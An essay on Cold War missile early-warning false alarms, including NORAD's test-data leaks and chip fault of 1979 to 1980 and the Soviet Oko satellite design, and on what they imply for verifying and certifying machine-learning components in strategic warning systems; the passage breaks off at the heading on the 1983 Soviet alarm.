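# What past failures of missile early warning imply for certifying AI in nuclear and other strategic systems

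## How missile warning works and what it means to certify it

A missile early-warning system consists of the sensors, computers, communication links and command posts that detect a missile attack and report it to the people who must decide how to respond. The United States and the Soviet Union both built such systems during the Cold War. The American system falsely reported attacks in 1979 and 1980, and the Soviet system did so in 1983. Officers recognised these reports as false before anyone fired a weapon. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how the US military is exploring machine learning for parts of the warning task. The earlier false alarms matter again because somebody will have to decide what evidence would make such software acceptable. That decision depends on how a warning travels from a sensor to a president, and on what engineers mean by verification,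 validation and certification.

### From launch to command post

Two US senators investigated the American missile warning system in 1980. Their detailed public report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divided the system into three parts: sensors, the computers and links that analysed and carried the sensors' data, and the command posts where officers judged what the data meant.

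The first warning of a missile attack would normally come from satellites. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, describes three satellites with infrared sensors that detected the intense heat of a burning rocket motor. Each flew about 21,000 nautical miles up in an orbit that matched the Earth's rotation, so it stayed over one place and could view most of a hemisphere. The system compared each new heat signature with those from earlier Soviet launches. Because the satellites covered the launch areas themselves, they gave the most warning time.

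Ground radars came next. A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echo from a solid object, so it can follow a missile after the motor has burned out and estimate where the warhead will land. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, had a range of about 3,000 miles and covered the approach of land-based missiles. Two newer radars called Pave Paws, in Massachusetts and California, covered missiles from submarines. Hart and Goldwater gave the expected order of detection and the route of the data:

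| Sensor | Main task | Expected time of detection | Command posts that received its data directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | All launches | Shortly after launch | All four |
| Pave Paws radars | Submarine-launched missiles | Within minutes of launch | All four |
| BMEWS radars | Land-based missiles | Several minutes later | NORAD only |
| PARCS radar, North Dakota | Land-based missiles | Last phase of flight | NORAD only |

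Dual phenomenology means confirming a launch with two sensors that rely on different physics, normally infrared satellites and radar. Reflected sunlight may look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it will not produce a radar echo moving along a missile's path. Hamre and colleagues reported that the Defense Department required data from two different subsystems for detection and confirmation. Richard Cammarota, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) that no significant action followed a satellite detection until a second source verified it, except where a single source supplied early and substantial evidence.

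The data came together at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command whose command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its computer system, the 427M, had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. One segment of the 427M processed and displayed warning data, and another tracked objects in orbit. A third handled all communications, receiving messages from the sensors and formatting and routing outgoing ones. GAO called this segment the most critical element of the system because everything passed through it.

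NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, supported the president and the defence secretary, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie in Maryland was its backup. For an attack from submarines, duty officers at these three posts could compare two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD. They could not check data from the BMEWS radars this way, because it reached them only after NORAD's computers had processed it. NORAD also transmitted filler messages continuously so that the other posts could tell that the links were working.

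### The three levels of conference

When data suggested a threat or were ambiguous, the four command posts discussed them in a formal emergency call. The lowest level of call, a missile display conference, connected the duty officers and was routine. Cammarota wrote that the Pentagon centre started it, while Hamre and colleagues wrote that NORAD did. In either case, NORAD's commander judged whether the evidence showed a threat to North America.

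If a threat seemed possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Participants could order first steps to protect US forces, including preparing airborne command posts for take-off. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater noted that nobody had ever convened one as of October 1980.

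The real procedures were somewhat more complicated than this ladder. The declassified White House records in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also mention a NUCFLASH conference, a separate kind of emergency call. The Archive is a research institute at George Washington University that collects and publishes declassified documents.

### Why officers act before they are certain

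A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. A missile from a submarine needed 15 minutes or less, and perhaps less still against a coastal target such as Washington. The president would have had only part of that time, because detecting and confirming the attack, alerting forces and passing on orders would also take minutes. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, William Odom (1979), a military aide in the White House who joined a threat assessment conference by telephone in October 1979, recalled wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

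Waiting for certainty put some forces at risk, because they would survive only if they moved early. Bombers on the ground had to take off before the first warheads arrived. In a June 1980 memo, since published by the National Security Archive, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that SAC sent crews to their aircraft and started engines "even when the data is known to be ambiguous". Analysts had also begun to doubt that land-based missiles could survive in their reinforced silos. One proposed remedy was to launch them while an attack was under way, which would make them as dependent on warning as the bombers were. Submarines at sea were the exception, and Hamre and colleagues expected them to remain safe for another decade or so.

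The warning system was itself a target, and submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of its ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. Officers might therefore have their best information only in the first minutes. War plans added to the time pressure, because planners had labelled command centres, air defences and missile and air bases in the Soviet Union and China as "time urgent" targets. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the ability to strike these targets as soon as warning arrived became a lasting priority.

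Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's habit of starting engines early. A crew can shut an engine down again, and senior civilian and military leaders still had to take many further steps before any bomber flew an attack mission. On this reasoning, how reliable a warning must be depends on what people will do with it. A false warning is tolerable when it triggers only a reversible precaution, but not when it is grounds for a launch.

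### False warnings and missed attacks

A warning system can fail in two ways. A false warning is a report of an attack that is not happening, whatever its cause. A missed attack is a real attack that the system reports too late or not at all.

Making a detector more sensitive trades one failure for the other. Suppose that software scores every infrared event by its resemblance to a missile launch and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *t*. Two probabilities then describe its errors:

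- false alarm rate = P(score ≥ *t*, given no missile)
- miss rate = P(score < *t*, given a missile)

Lowering the threshold *t* raises the false alarm rate and reduces the miss rate. In an invented example, harmless events score 0 on average and missiles score 4, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2 gives a false alarm rate and a miss rate of 2.3 per cent each. Lowering the threshold to 1 cuts the miss rate to about 0.1 per cent but raises the false alarm rate to 16 per cent. Raising it to 3 swaps those two figures. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both rates at once, but better information can. If an improved sensor raised the average missile score to 6, a threshold of 3 would hold both rates to about 0.1 per cent. A second sensor that relies on different physics can also provide better information, though waiting for it takes time.

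A large attack is harder to miss than a single missile because each launch gives the sensors another chance to detect the attack. The trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is sharpest for an attack with one or a few missiles, because there are few signals to compare.

The people who ran the American system knew all this. Hart and Goldwater described the balance between missing launches and flooding the system with irrelevant data as "a continuing problem", and it remained one thirty years later. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, SAC's successor in charge of nuclear forces. The instruction treats the rate of anomalous reports as adjustable, but says that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". It also sets the balance differently for different users. Troops in a war zone may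 have only a few minutes before a short-range missile lands, so their commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. For warning of a strategic attack on the United States, the instruction allows "little room for error".

In peacetime, an operator in the war-zone system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which guards against accidental release. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one, which saves time but removes a safeguard when a false report could do the most harm.

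### Internal faults and misclassifications

False warnings come from either misclassifications or internal faults. In a misclassification, a sensor picks up a real signal and the system wrongly identifies it as a missile. Hart and Goldwater noted that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface can resemble a missile in infrared, and the 2011 instruction lists aurora and solar glare among the sources of background noise. In an internal fault, the system's own computers, links or test data create the warning without any outside signal. The American false warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 were internal faults, and the Soviet one of 1983 was a misclassification.

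Engineers can reduce misclassifications by raising the detection threshold, but the system will then miss more attacks. A higher threshold does not prevent false alarms caused by a fault in a computer that handles the data after detection. An officer who suspects such a fault can check the data straight from the sensors, which should show nothing if the fault caused the alarm. This check would not expose a misclassification, because the sensor has detected something real. The officer needs a different kind of sensor to find out what it is.

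### The system today

The current American system has the same basic design but newer equipment. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive from the part of the US Space Force that runs the sensors, describes two generations of satellites, the Defense Support Program and the newer Space-Based Infrared System. Most fly in the same kind of orbit as the 1980 satellites, but some of the newer sensors follow highly elliptical orbits. A control station in Colorado processes their data. It has a full backup, and another station is meant to keep working in a nuclear war.

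The seven ground radars, including upgraded ones in Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Alaska, now also track targets for missile defence and objects in space. Data go to Missile Warning Centers and to NORAD's command centre, which pass assessments to American and Canadian leaders. Dual phenomenology remains in place. According to the directive, the satellites' outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Because the same satellites serve war-zone and strategic users, a flaw in this shared layer could affect both kinds of warning at once, as Hayes points out.

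### Learned components, verification, validation and certification

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers. Agahi describes an example that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses machine learning to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile, based on its speed, shape and altitude. A programmer could write a rule for the same job, such as a limit on speed at a given altitude, but in the learned version training sets the limits and how they combine. The boundary between learned and written rules is not perfectly sharp, since the satellites of 1980 already relied on recorded signatures of earlier launches.

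Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. After the false warnings of June 1980, the contractor Teledyne Brown Engineering audited the 427M's software. Its early findings, which Hart and Goldwater reprinted, included good traceability from requirements to test plans, procedures and reports, so an engineer could start from a written requirement and find the test that covered it.

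Validation checks whether the specification and the system suit the real task. For a warning computer, that includes checking whether it can process data fast enough during an actual attack. The 427M did poorly on this check. In 1970, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had directed NORAD to use standard military command computers, whose hardware and software were not designed for real-time work. GAO found that the machines lacked capacity and that NORAD had put off 49 missile-warning requirements as a result. The Air Force's inspector general judged the finished 427M a failure because it did not meet its users' needs.

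The system thus had well-organized tests but did not do the job its users needed. This can happen because once managers defer a requirement, testers no longer have to check it, and the software can pass every remaining test while the need goes unmet. The audit was preliminary and mainly covered how the software segments fitted together, so it does not prove that the whole 427M met its specification. A separate check of the wiring found errors.

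NORAD's filler messages are a clearer case of software that can pass verification and fail validation. Until the summer of 1980, these messages, which were sent to test the lines, had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. Software that sent them exactly as specified would pass verification. But the specification was poor for the task, because any fault that changed a zero to another digit would turn a routine test into a report of an attack. NORAD later switched to a format without missile counts.

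Certification is a formal decision by a responsible authority that the evidence is good enough for a stated use. In missile warning, an office of US Strategic Command certifies the infrared satellites' data for the war-zone network and the strategic network. The stated use matters because a rate of false reports that is acceptable in the war-zone network could be unacceptable in the strategic one.

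Learned components make validation harder. Nobody can write down everything that distinguishes a missile's heat from other heat, so training examples have to serve as part of the specification. If those examples omit a condition, such as sunlight at an unusual angle, a test set from the same source will probably omit it too, and the component can pass without having been trained or tested on it.

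## False data created inside the system: NORAD in 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980, screens in American command posts showed a large missile attack while the satellites and radars detected nothing. NORAD's own equipment had created the data. In November the data came from a simulated attack that NORAD used for testing. In June a failing component was altering messages to the other command posts. The faults were technically unrelated, but both introduced false data between the sensors and the screens. The data had the same format as a genuine warning, so the receiving computers displayed them.

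### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

NORAD was still developing the 427M in 1979 and tested new software on the computers that handled live warnings. Its officers knew this was a problem. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on the false warnings, includes a NORAD message about a briefing for Senator Hart after the incident. The briefers told Hart that NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one because of "lack of funds".

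On 9 November 1979 a test attack scenario got into NORAD's live warning display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the staff there could not tell at once that they were false. Twelve days later, Odom forwarded the explanation Defence Secretary Brown had written for President Carter (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). According to Brown, NORAD's system automatically sent the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as its designers had intended for a real attack.

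The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president or the defence secretary on board.

Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that data directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. The conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm, and nobody called a missile attack conference. Brown told Carter that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread. He also wrote that a repeat was no longer possible, because NORAD had banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning.

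The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that its forces were under reliable control.

Accounts of the incident differ on its timing and the number of missiles displayed. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data flowed into the live computers for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. The National Security Archive also gives eight minutes, and reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles. These figures may be compatible with Brown's. His six minutes could be the time until the officers finished their evaluation, and the eight minutes the time until NORAD's formal assessment. His figure of 200 covers only missiles launched from submarines.

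Accounts of how US nuclear forces reacted are harder to reconcile. Brown wrote that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews were on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces were on full alert. Brown was defending a system in his charge, but his version is probably the better evidence because he was writing secretly to the president within two weeks of the event. Bomber crews did go to their aircraft in June 1980, and later writers may have merged the incidents.

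### The story of the training tape

According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was already running as a test of the 427M when it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The Archive calls the popular version, in which a technician put a training tape into a NORAD computer by mistake, a distortion. That version, which Wright repeats, comes from press reports based on Pentagon briefings in November 1979. A tape does seem to have played some part. Later that month the State Department told NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape, and that no operator had made an error.

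A NORAD Operations Review Board, similar to the boards that investigate aircraft accidents, spent four months on analysis and tests but could not reproduce the exact way in which a device called the Message Generator Recorder had failed. The last test was on 14 February 1980. In a March 1980 letter, since published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, Lieutenant General James Hartinger, summarised the board's findings and left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

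Later official accounts were more definite. In 1981, GAO attributed the November alarm to procedural error. Its head, Bowsher (1985), spoke of "lax test procedures" in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, his testimony to a House subcommittee. Neither account explained how the test data had reached the live display.

The right repair depends on which version is true. If a technician mounted the wrong tape, clearer labels and a second person's check would help. If a device or program moved the data without anyone ordering it, those measures would not help, and NORAD would have to physically separate the test equipment from the live system.

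### Test data leaks again

Test data reached the live system twice more in March 1980, on consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memos on the incidents.

On 5 March engineers were testing the new Pave Paws radar in California, which was not yet in service, while a NORAD general monitored the work. Two simulations went well. In the next one, the radar's computer misidentified a simulated target as real and sent the data to NORAD, which convened a missile display conference about a minute later. Staff quickly recognised the error.

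The test on 6 March involved a satellite ground station, SAC, the Pentagon and NORAD. All participants had 72 hours' notice. Lights in NORAD's command post showed that a test was in progress, and an open telephone line connected all the users. Two hours into the test, an operator at the satellite station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. In their memo, the Joint Chiefs attributed the mistake to that operator. But William Perry, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, wrote in his memo that an operator at Buckley, in Colorado, had caused the error by giving the wrong order.

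No forces moved on either day, and everyone concerned heard of the problem immediately on 6 March because the telephone line was open. But the memos also recorded that staff had followed normal procedures in both tests. Brown's November rule, which required coordination and warning before a test, could not have prevented the second leak, because the participants had been coordinating for three days. In his letter, dated a week later, Hartinger gave an assurance that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of November.

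Tests of this kind are hard to make safe. To check that a warning will travel correctly from a radar to the Pentagon, engineers have to send data that resembles a warning down the same lines. Only a label, a switch setting or a line of software distinguishes the test from an attack. If that marker fails, the rest of the system, working as designed, will treat the test data as a real warning.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes what may be an earlier case, a false report from a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, in October 1962. Someone had inserted a test tape simulating a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon and appeared on the radar. The operators reported an attack heading for Florida, and rechecking their data seemed to confirm it. NORAD realised that the alarm was false when the expected explosion did not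 happen. This is a secondary account written long afterwards, so it carries less weight than the 1980 memos. If the account is accurate, the test data and a real echo supported each other, and rechecking the radar data did not reveal the error.

### Twos in place of zeros

The alarms of May and June 1980 came from the messages that NORAD sent continuously to check its lines. These messages had the format of an attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A device called a communications multiplexer formatted them for transmission to the other command posts. In the spring of 1980 it began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a count of 000 could become 002 or 200.

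A single bit stuck at 1 could have this effect. In the usual binary codes, the digit 0 ends in 0000 and the digit 2 ends in 0010, so one stuck bit can turn a 0 into a 2.

NORAD could not see the error because its own screens received their data by another route, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The other command posts saw different false numbers at different times because the 2s appeared in different parts of the messages each one received.

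The first episode, on 28 May, lasted about six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and the one at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The numbers disappeared before anyone acted. NORAD began a technical investigation but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later.

The table below combines three accounts of the night of 3 June. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a talking paper by a NORAD staff officer, has the fullest set of clock times. The table uses its minutes and gives the hour in Washington time. Brown timed several events as intervals after the first false display, and the table counts these intervals from 2:25 a.m.

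| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 | The Pentagon's display shows missiles that pose no threat, then clears within seconds | Budura |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumps to 200 | Department of Defense |
| 2:27 | SAC sounds its alarm, and crews go to their aircraft and start engines | Budura |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that all is clear | Budura |
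| Soon after | SAC's display clears, and crews stop their engines but stay aboard | Hart and Goldwater |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles | Department of Defense |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles | Department of Defense |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference | Budura |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the data as false | Budura |
| 2:43 | NORAD turns off its output for six minutes, and the false displays stop | Budura |
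| 2:49 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference | Budura |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post | Budura |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack | Budura |
| 2:57 | The threat assessment conference ends | Budura |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert | Department of Defense |

The accounts differ on some points. Hart and Goldwater put the first display at about 2:26 and wrote that SAC telephoned NORAD about it straight away. Neither Brown nor Budura mentioned the call. Brown wrote that no other command centre displayed a warning when SAC's did, which leaves out the brief Pentagon display at 2:21.

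Accounts also differ on why the threat assessment conference was called. By Brown's account, the Pentagon's duty officer called it after the display changed to show 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, and then asked for NORAD's assessment. Hart and Goldwater wrote that all the command posts already believed the data were false, and that the officer called the conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Budura's times give some support to Hart and Goldwater's version, since they show that the false displays had stopped six minutes before the conference.

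Whatever the officer intended, the conference led Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off. Hart and Goldwater say it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, while Budura lists the launch three minutes before NORAD's formal report. Both could be right if the order went out at 2:51 and the aircraft took off a few minutes later. It stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post, near Washington, taxied into position but did not take off.

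The June alarm may also be the source of an anecdote in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became director of the CIA. In Gates's account, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was due to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates these calls to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better. The November alarm began shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The June alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington, with 200 missiles and then 2,020 on SAC's screens.

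### The repeat on 6 June

After 3 June, NORAD installed what Budura called a "software trap", which was supposed to recognise the same error if it happened again, alert the system and interrupt the false data. Engineers then returned all the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce and trace the fault.

They succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not immediately identify the error, and the false data went out again. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's display showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Two minutes later, SAC sent its crews to start their engines, and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD formally reported no attack about ninety seconds after that, and the conference ended within another minute. But false numbers kept appearing for ten more minutes, and SAC ended its alert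 17 minutes after the first false display.

The records of the 6 June incident also conflict. Hart and Goldwater put the first false display at 3:38 p.m., while Budura puts it at 3:49 p.m. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day. This appears to be a mistake, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written the same day, records that the incident did not reach that level. The president's airborne command post did not move this time.

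Brown did not tell Carter why the trap had failed. He described the situation as "very serious" and wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. NORAD stopped using the multiplexer's minicomputer and switched to a backup system with completely different hardware and software. The switch left officers without some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

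### How certain was the diagnosis?

Brown's memo of 7 June blamed the minicomputer. Within ten days, investigators had instead traced the fault to a 46-cent integrated circuit on the board that connected the minicomputer to the communications line. According to the Pentagon's announcement of 17 June 1980, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' hearing record, *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), NORAD had "high confidence" in this conclusion, and a task force of outside experts thought it highly probable. At the hearing in May 1981, Richard DeLauer, Perry's successor, showed the committee a duplicate of the board and told members, without qualification, "It was a failure of a chip."

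The investigators suspected the chip because all three episodes occurred with the computers in the same configuration and most of the false numbers consisted of 2s and 0s. Texas Instruments, the Air Force Academy and two other laboratories or contractors examined tarnish on the chip's pins, and all four concluded that it had not caused the failure.

But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD had reproduced the error on 6 June, but the two statements probably refer to different tests. On 6 June NORAD ran the whole system, set up as it had been three days earlier, while the later tests were of the suspected circuit. An intermittent fault can depend on temperature, voltage or signals from neighbouring parts, so it may disappear when those conditions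 change.

Some of the numbers also fit the explanation poorly. A 2 in place of a 0 gives 200 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 of 28 May or the 6 of 6 June. Three separate 2s might have added up to 6 on a display that showed totals. In the binary codes described above, changing a 0 into a 9 or a 6 requires two altered bits. The chip is still the most likely cause, but the published explanation does not cover everything the officers saw.

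The Pentagon announced that replacing the chip would correct this particular problem. It said it would also improve error detection in case another part failed in a similar way.

### What the investigators blamed

GAO distinguished between two sets of problems. The first was the 427M's late delivery and poor performance, which it blamed on divided management and on the standard military computers that NORAD had been told to use. In 1975 eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices shared the work, and only one of the offices was at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, unsuccessfully, for the programme office to move closer. Making the standard software work in real time cost nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of NORAD's software resources. In 1981 GAO expected the system to finish testing and reach what the Air Force called initial operational capability that November,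 five years late.

GAO attributed the false warnings to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and found no law, policy or purchasing rule that had caused them. Hart and Goldwater were disturbed by how the Air Force had divided responsibility for missile warning among several commands, but they found no evidence that this had contributed to the June incidents.

GAO's division looks too simple, at least for November. NORAD was testing on live equipment because it had been refused the money for a test computer, and that was a decision about resources. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, made a broader criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes because they were reluctant to admit organisational failings, and that the false warnings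 were symptoms of more serious problems in the design of the command system.

The June incidents fit this criticism. The Pentagon listed "faulty message design" as a cause, along with the failed chip. If the line-check messages had contained no missile counts, the same chip would have produced a garbled test message. With an effective check on outgoing messages, the computers could have rejected the altered ones. If NORAD's officers had been able to see what their equipment was transmitting, they could have found the source of the numbers on 28 May or in the first minutes of 3 June.

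### The repairs

NORAD and SAC made changes aimed at each of these weaknesses, most of them by the end of 1980:

| Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested new software on the live computers | An off-site test facility that duplicated the functions of the 427M, at a cost of $16 million |
| Computers did not detect altered messages | Error-detecting codes, and software that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it |
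| Line-check messages had the format of attack warnings | A standard communications test message without missile counts |
| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm whenever a real warning went out |
| SAC alerted its crews on any indication of attack | An instruction to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first, under most conditions |
| Command posts had no standing way to compare displays | Voice circuits that stayed open all the time |

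The test facility in Colorado Springs was a larger version of the computer that NORAD had earlier failed to get. Hart and Goldwater noted that, after the alarms, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in under two, and the facility began work on 29 September 1980. GAO expected it to prevent another alarm like that of November 1979, because NORAD would no longer test software on the live system. The facility could not prevent leaks like those of March 1980, because one began at a radar site and the other during a test of the live links, which cannot be done at a separate site.

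The main error-detecting code was a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by another number that both ends have agreed on, using arithmetic without carrying, and adds the remainder to the end of the message. The receiver divides everything that arrives by the same number, and if anything is left over, the message has changed on the way. For example, if the message is the digit 0 (0000 in binary) and the agreed number is 1011, the remainder is 000, so the sender transmits 0000000. If a fault turns the digit into a 2, the receiver gets 0010000. Dividing that by 1011 leaves 110, so the receiver rejects the message. Real systems use longer remainders, and a 16-bit remainder misses only about one random corruption in 65,000.

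The code can detect only changes that happen after the sender has calculated the remainder. It was a good remedy for the fault of June 1980, in which the suspect chip sat at the end of the process, between the minicomputer and the line. It would not have caught the error of November 1979, because the computers would have calculated a correct remainder for the simulated attack and every receiver would have accepted it.

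GAO also reported that NORAD's commander now had to release every outgoing warning message. This protects against unintended messages, but it adds a step to a procedure that may have to finish within minutes.

DeLauer told Congress that a team of outside experts had unanimously approved the repairs in October 1980. Brown returned the 427M to normal operation on 6 November, and DeLauer said it had worked "without flaw" in the six months since. Others were less satisfied with the system as a whole. The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* reported that GAO's acting head called NORAD's situation "very close to critical", while Hartinger defended the improvements. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. attack warning system 'obsolete'* reported that the House committee called the warning system dangerously obsolete in 1982.

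### Errors that nobody had counted

The effect of the repairs is difficult to judge because nobody knew how often such errors had happened before. NORAD did count its conferences, and Hart and Goldwater reported 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. They wrote that all 3,703 routine conferences followed either a change in the arrangement of the sensors or a real physical event the sensors had detected.

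Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen told the senators that such incidents might happen two or three times a year, but without records this was a guess. The declassified documents show five such incidents between 5 March and 6 June 1980 alone, from three separate causes. Test data prompted the conferences of 5 and 6 March, so it is not clear where they belong in the senators' figures.

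Because records were missing, earlier signs of the fault may also have been lost. The display on 28 May lasted six seconds and led to no action. If the same chip had produced a similar flicker in April, an officer could have dismissed it, and an engineer looking for a pattern in June would have found no record of it.

Bowsher returned to the subject in testimony to the subcommittee in September 1985. In August 1981 the Joint Chiefs had released NORAD from the requirement to use the standard computers, but those machines were still running, and the Defense Department did not expect modern replacements before 1992. NORAD and the other command posts still processed some data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980 and had since resolved about half of the differences. Bowsher said NORAD had dealt with the specific deficiencies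 behind the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped". He gave no number for these events in his public testimony.

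## Real signals mistaken for missiles: the Soviet alarm of 1983 and similar cases

Checking data directly from the sensors exposed the American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. That check could not help the officers in a Soviet bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, because one of their satellites had detected a real infrared signal. The warning system reported it as five missiles launched from the United States. The signal was probably sunlight reflected off clouds, which the satellite's designers had tried to exclude.

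### How the Oko satellites watched for missiles

The satellite was part of Oko ("eye" in Russian), the first Soviet warning system in space. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes the orbit as a long ellipse, about 600 km above the Earth at its lowest point and 39,700 km at its highest. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day and spent most of that time near the high point, where it moved slowest. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) puts the high point at about 32,000 km, but that orbit would take less than ten hours, not the twelve the paper states, so Podvig's later figures are probably right.

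American warning satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth, while Oko satellites looked across it at a shallow angle, with the US missile fields near the edge of the disc. Once a day, an Oko satellite reached the high point of its orbit over northern Europe. It then stayed less than 12 degrees above the horizon for about six hours, as seen from an American missile at the end of its powered flight. From this angle, a missile that had climbed out of the lower atmosphere appeared against black space. According to Podvig, Oko's sensors could not detect a missile against the Earth's surface.

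The black background and the air between the ground and the satellite were both reasons to expect few false alarms from sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors used narrow infrared bands, at wavelengths of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a rocket's exhaust emit strongly in these bands, while the same gases in cold air absorb light at these wavelengths. Little of the sunlight reflected off low clouds or snow would therefore get through the long, slanting stretch of air to the satellite.

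If *T* is the fraction of light that passes straight up through the air above a cloud, the fraction that reaches a satellite at an angle *h* above the horizon is roughly *T* to the power 1/sin *h*. At 10 degrees, the light's path through the air is nearly six times as long as the vertical one. If, for example, half the light would pass straight up, less than 2 per cent would reach the satellite.

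The method also delayed detection, because the same air blocked the satellite's view of the missile. A satellite observing at 2.7 micrometres would not detect a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 km, and one observing at 4.3 micrometres would not detect it until it had climbed 30 to 40 km. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of warning to get fewer false alarms.

Podvig also gives more practical reasons for the design. A satellite in a fixed position over the United States would have been out of sight of every ground station on Soviet territory. Early Oko satellites lasted only about two years on average, and replacing them in a higher orbit would have cost more.

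The designers knew that sunlight could still interfere with the satellites' sensors. Four satellites were enough for a continuous watch, but the full system was to have nine, in separate orbital planes, so that several could watch the missile fields at once. The sun or a reflection off clouds was unlikely to blind them all.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

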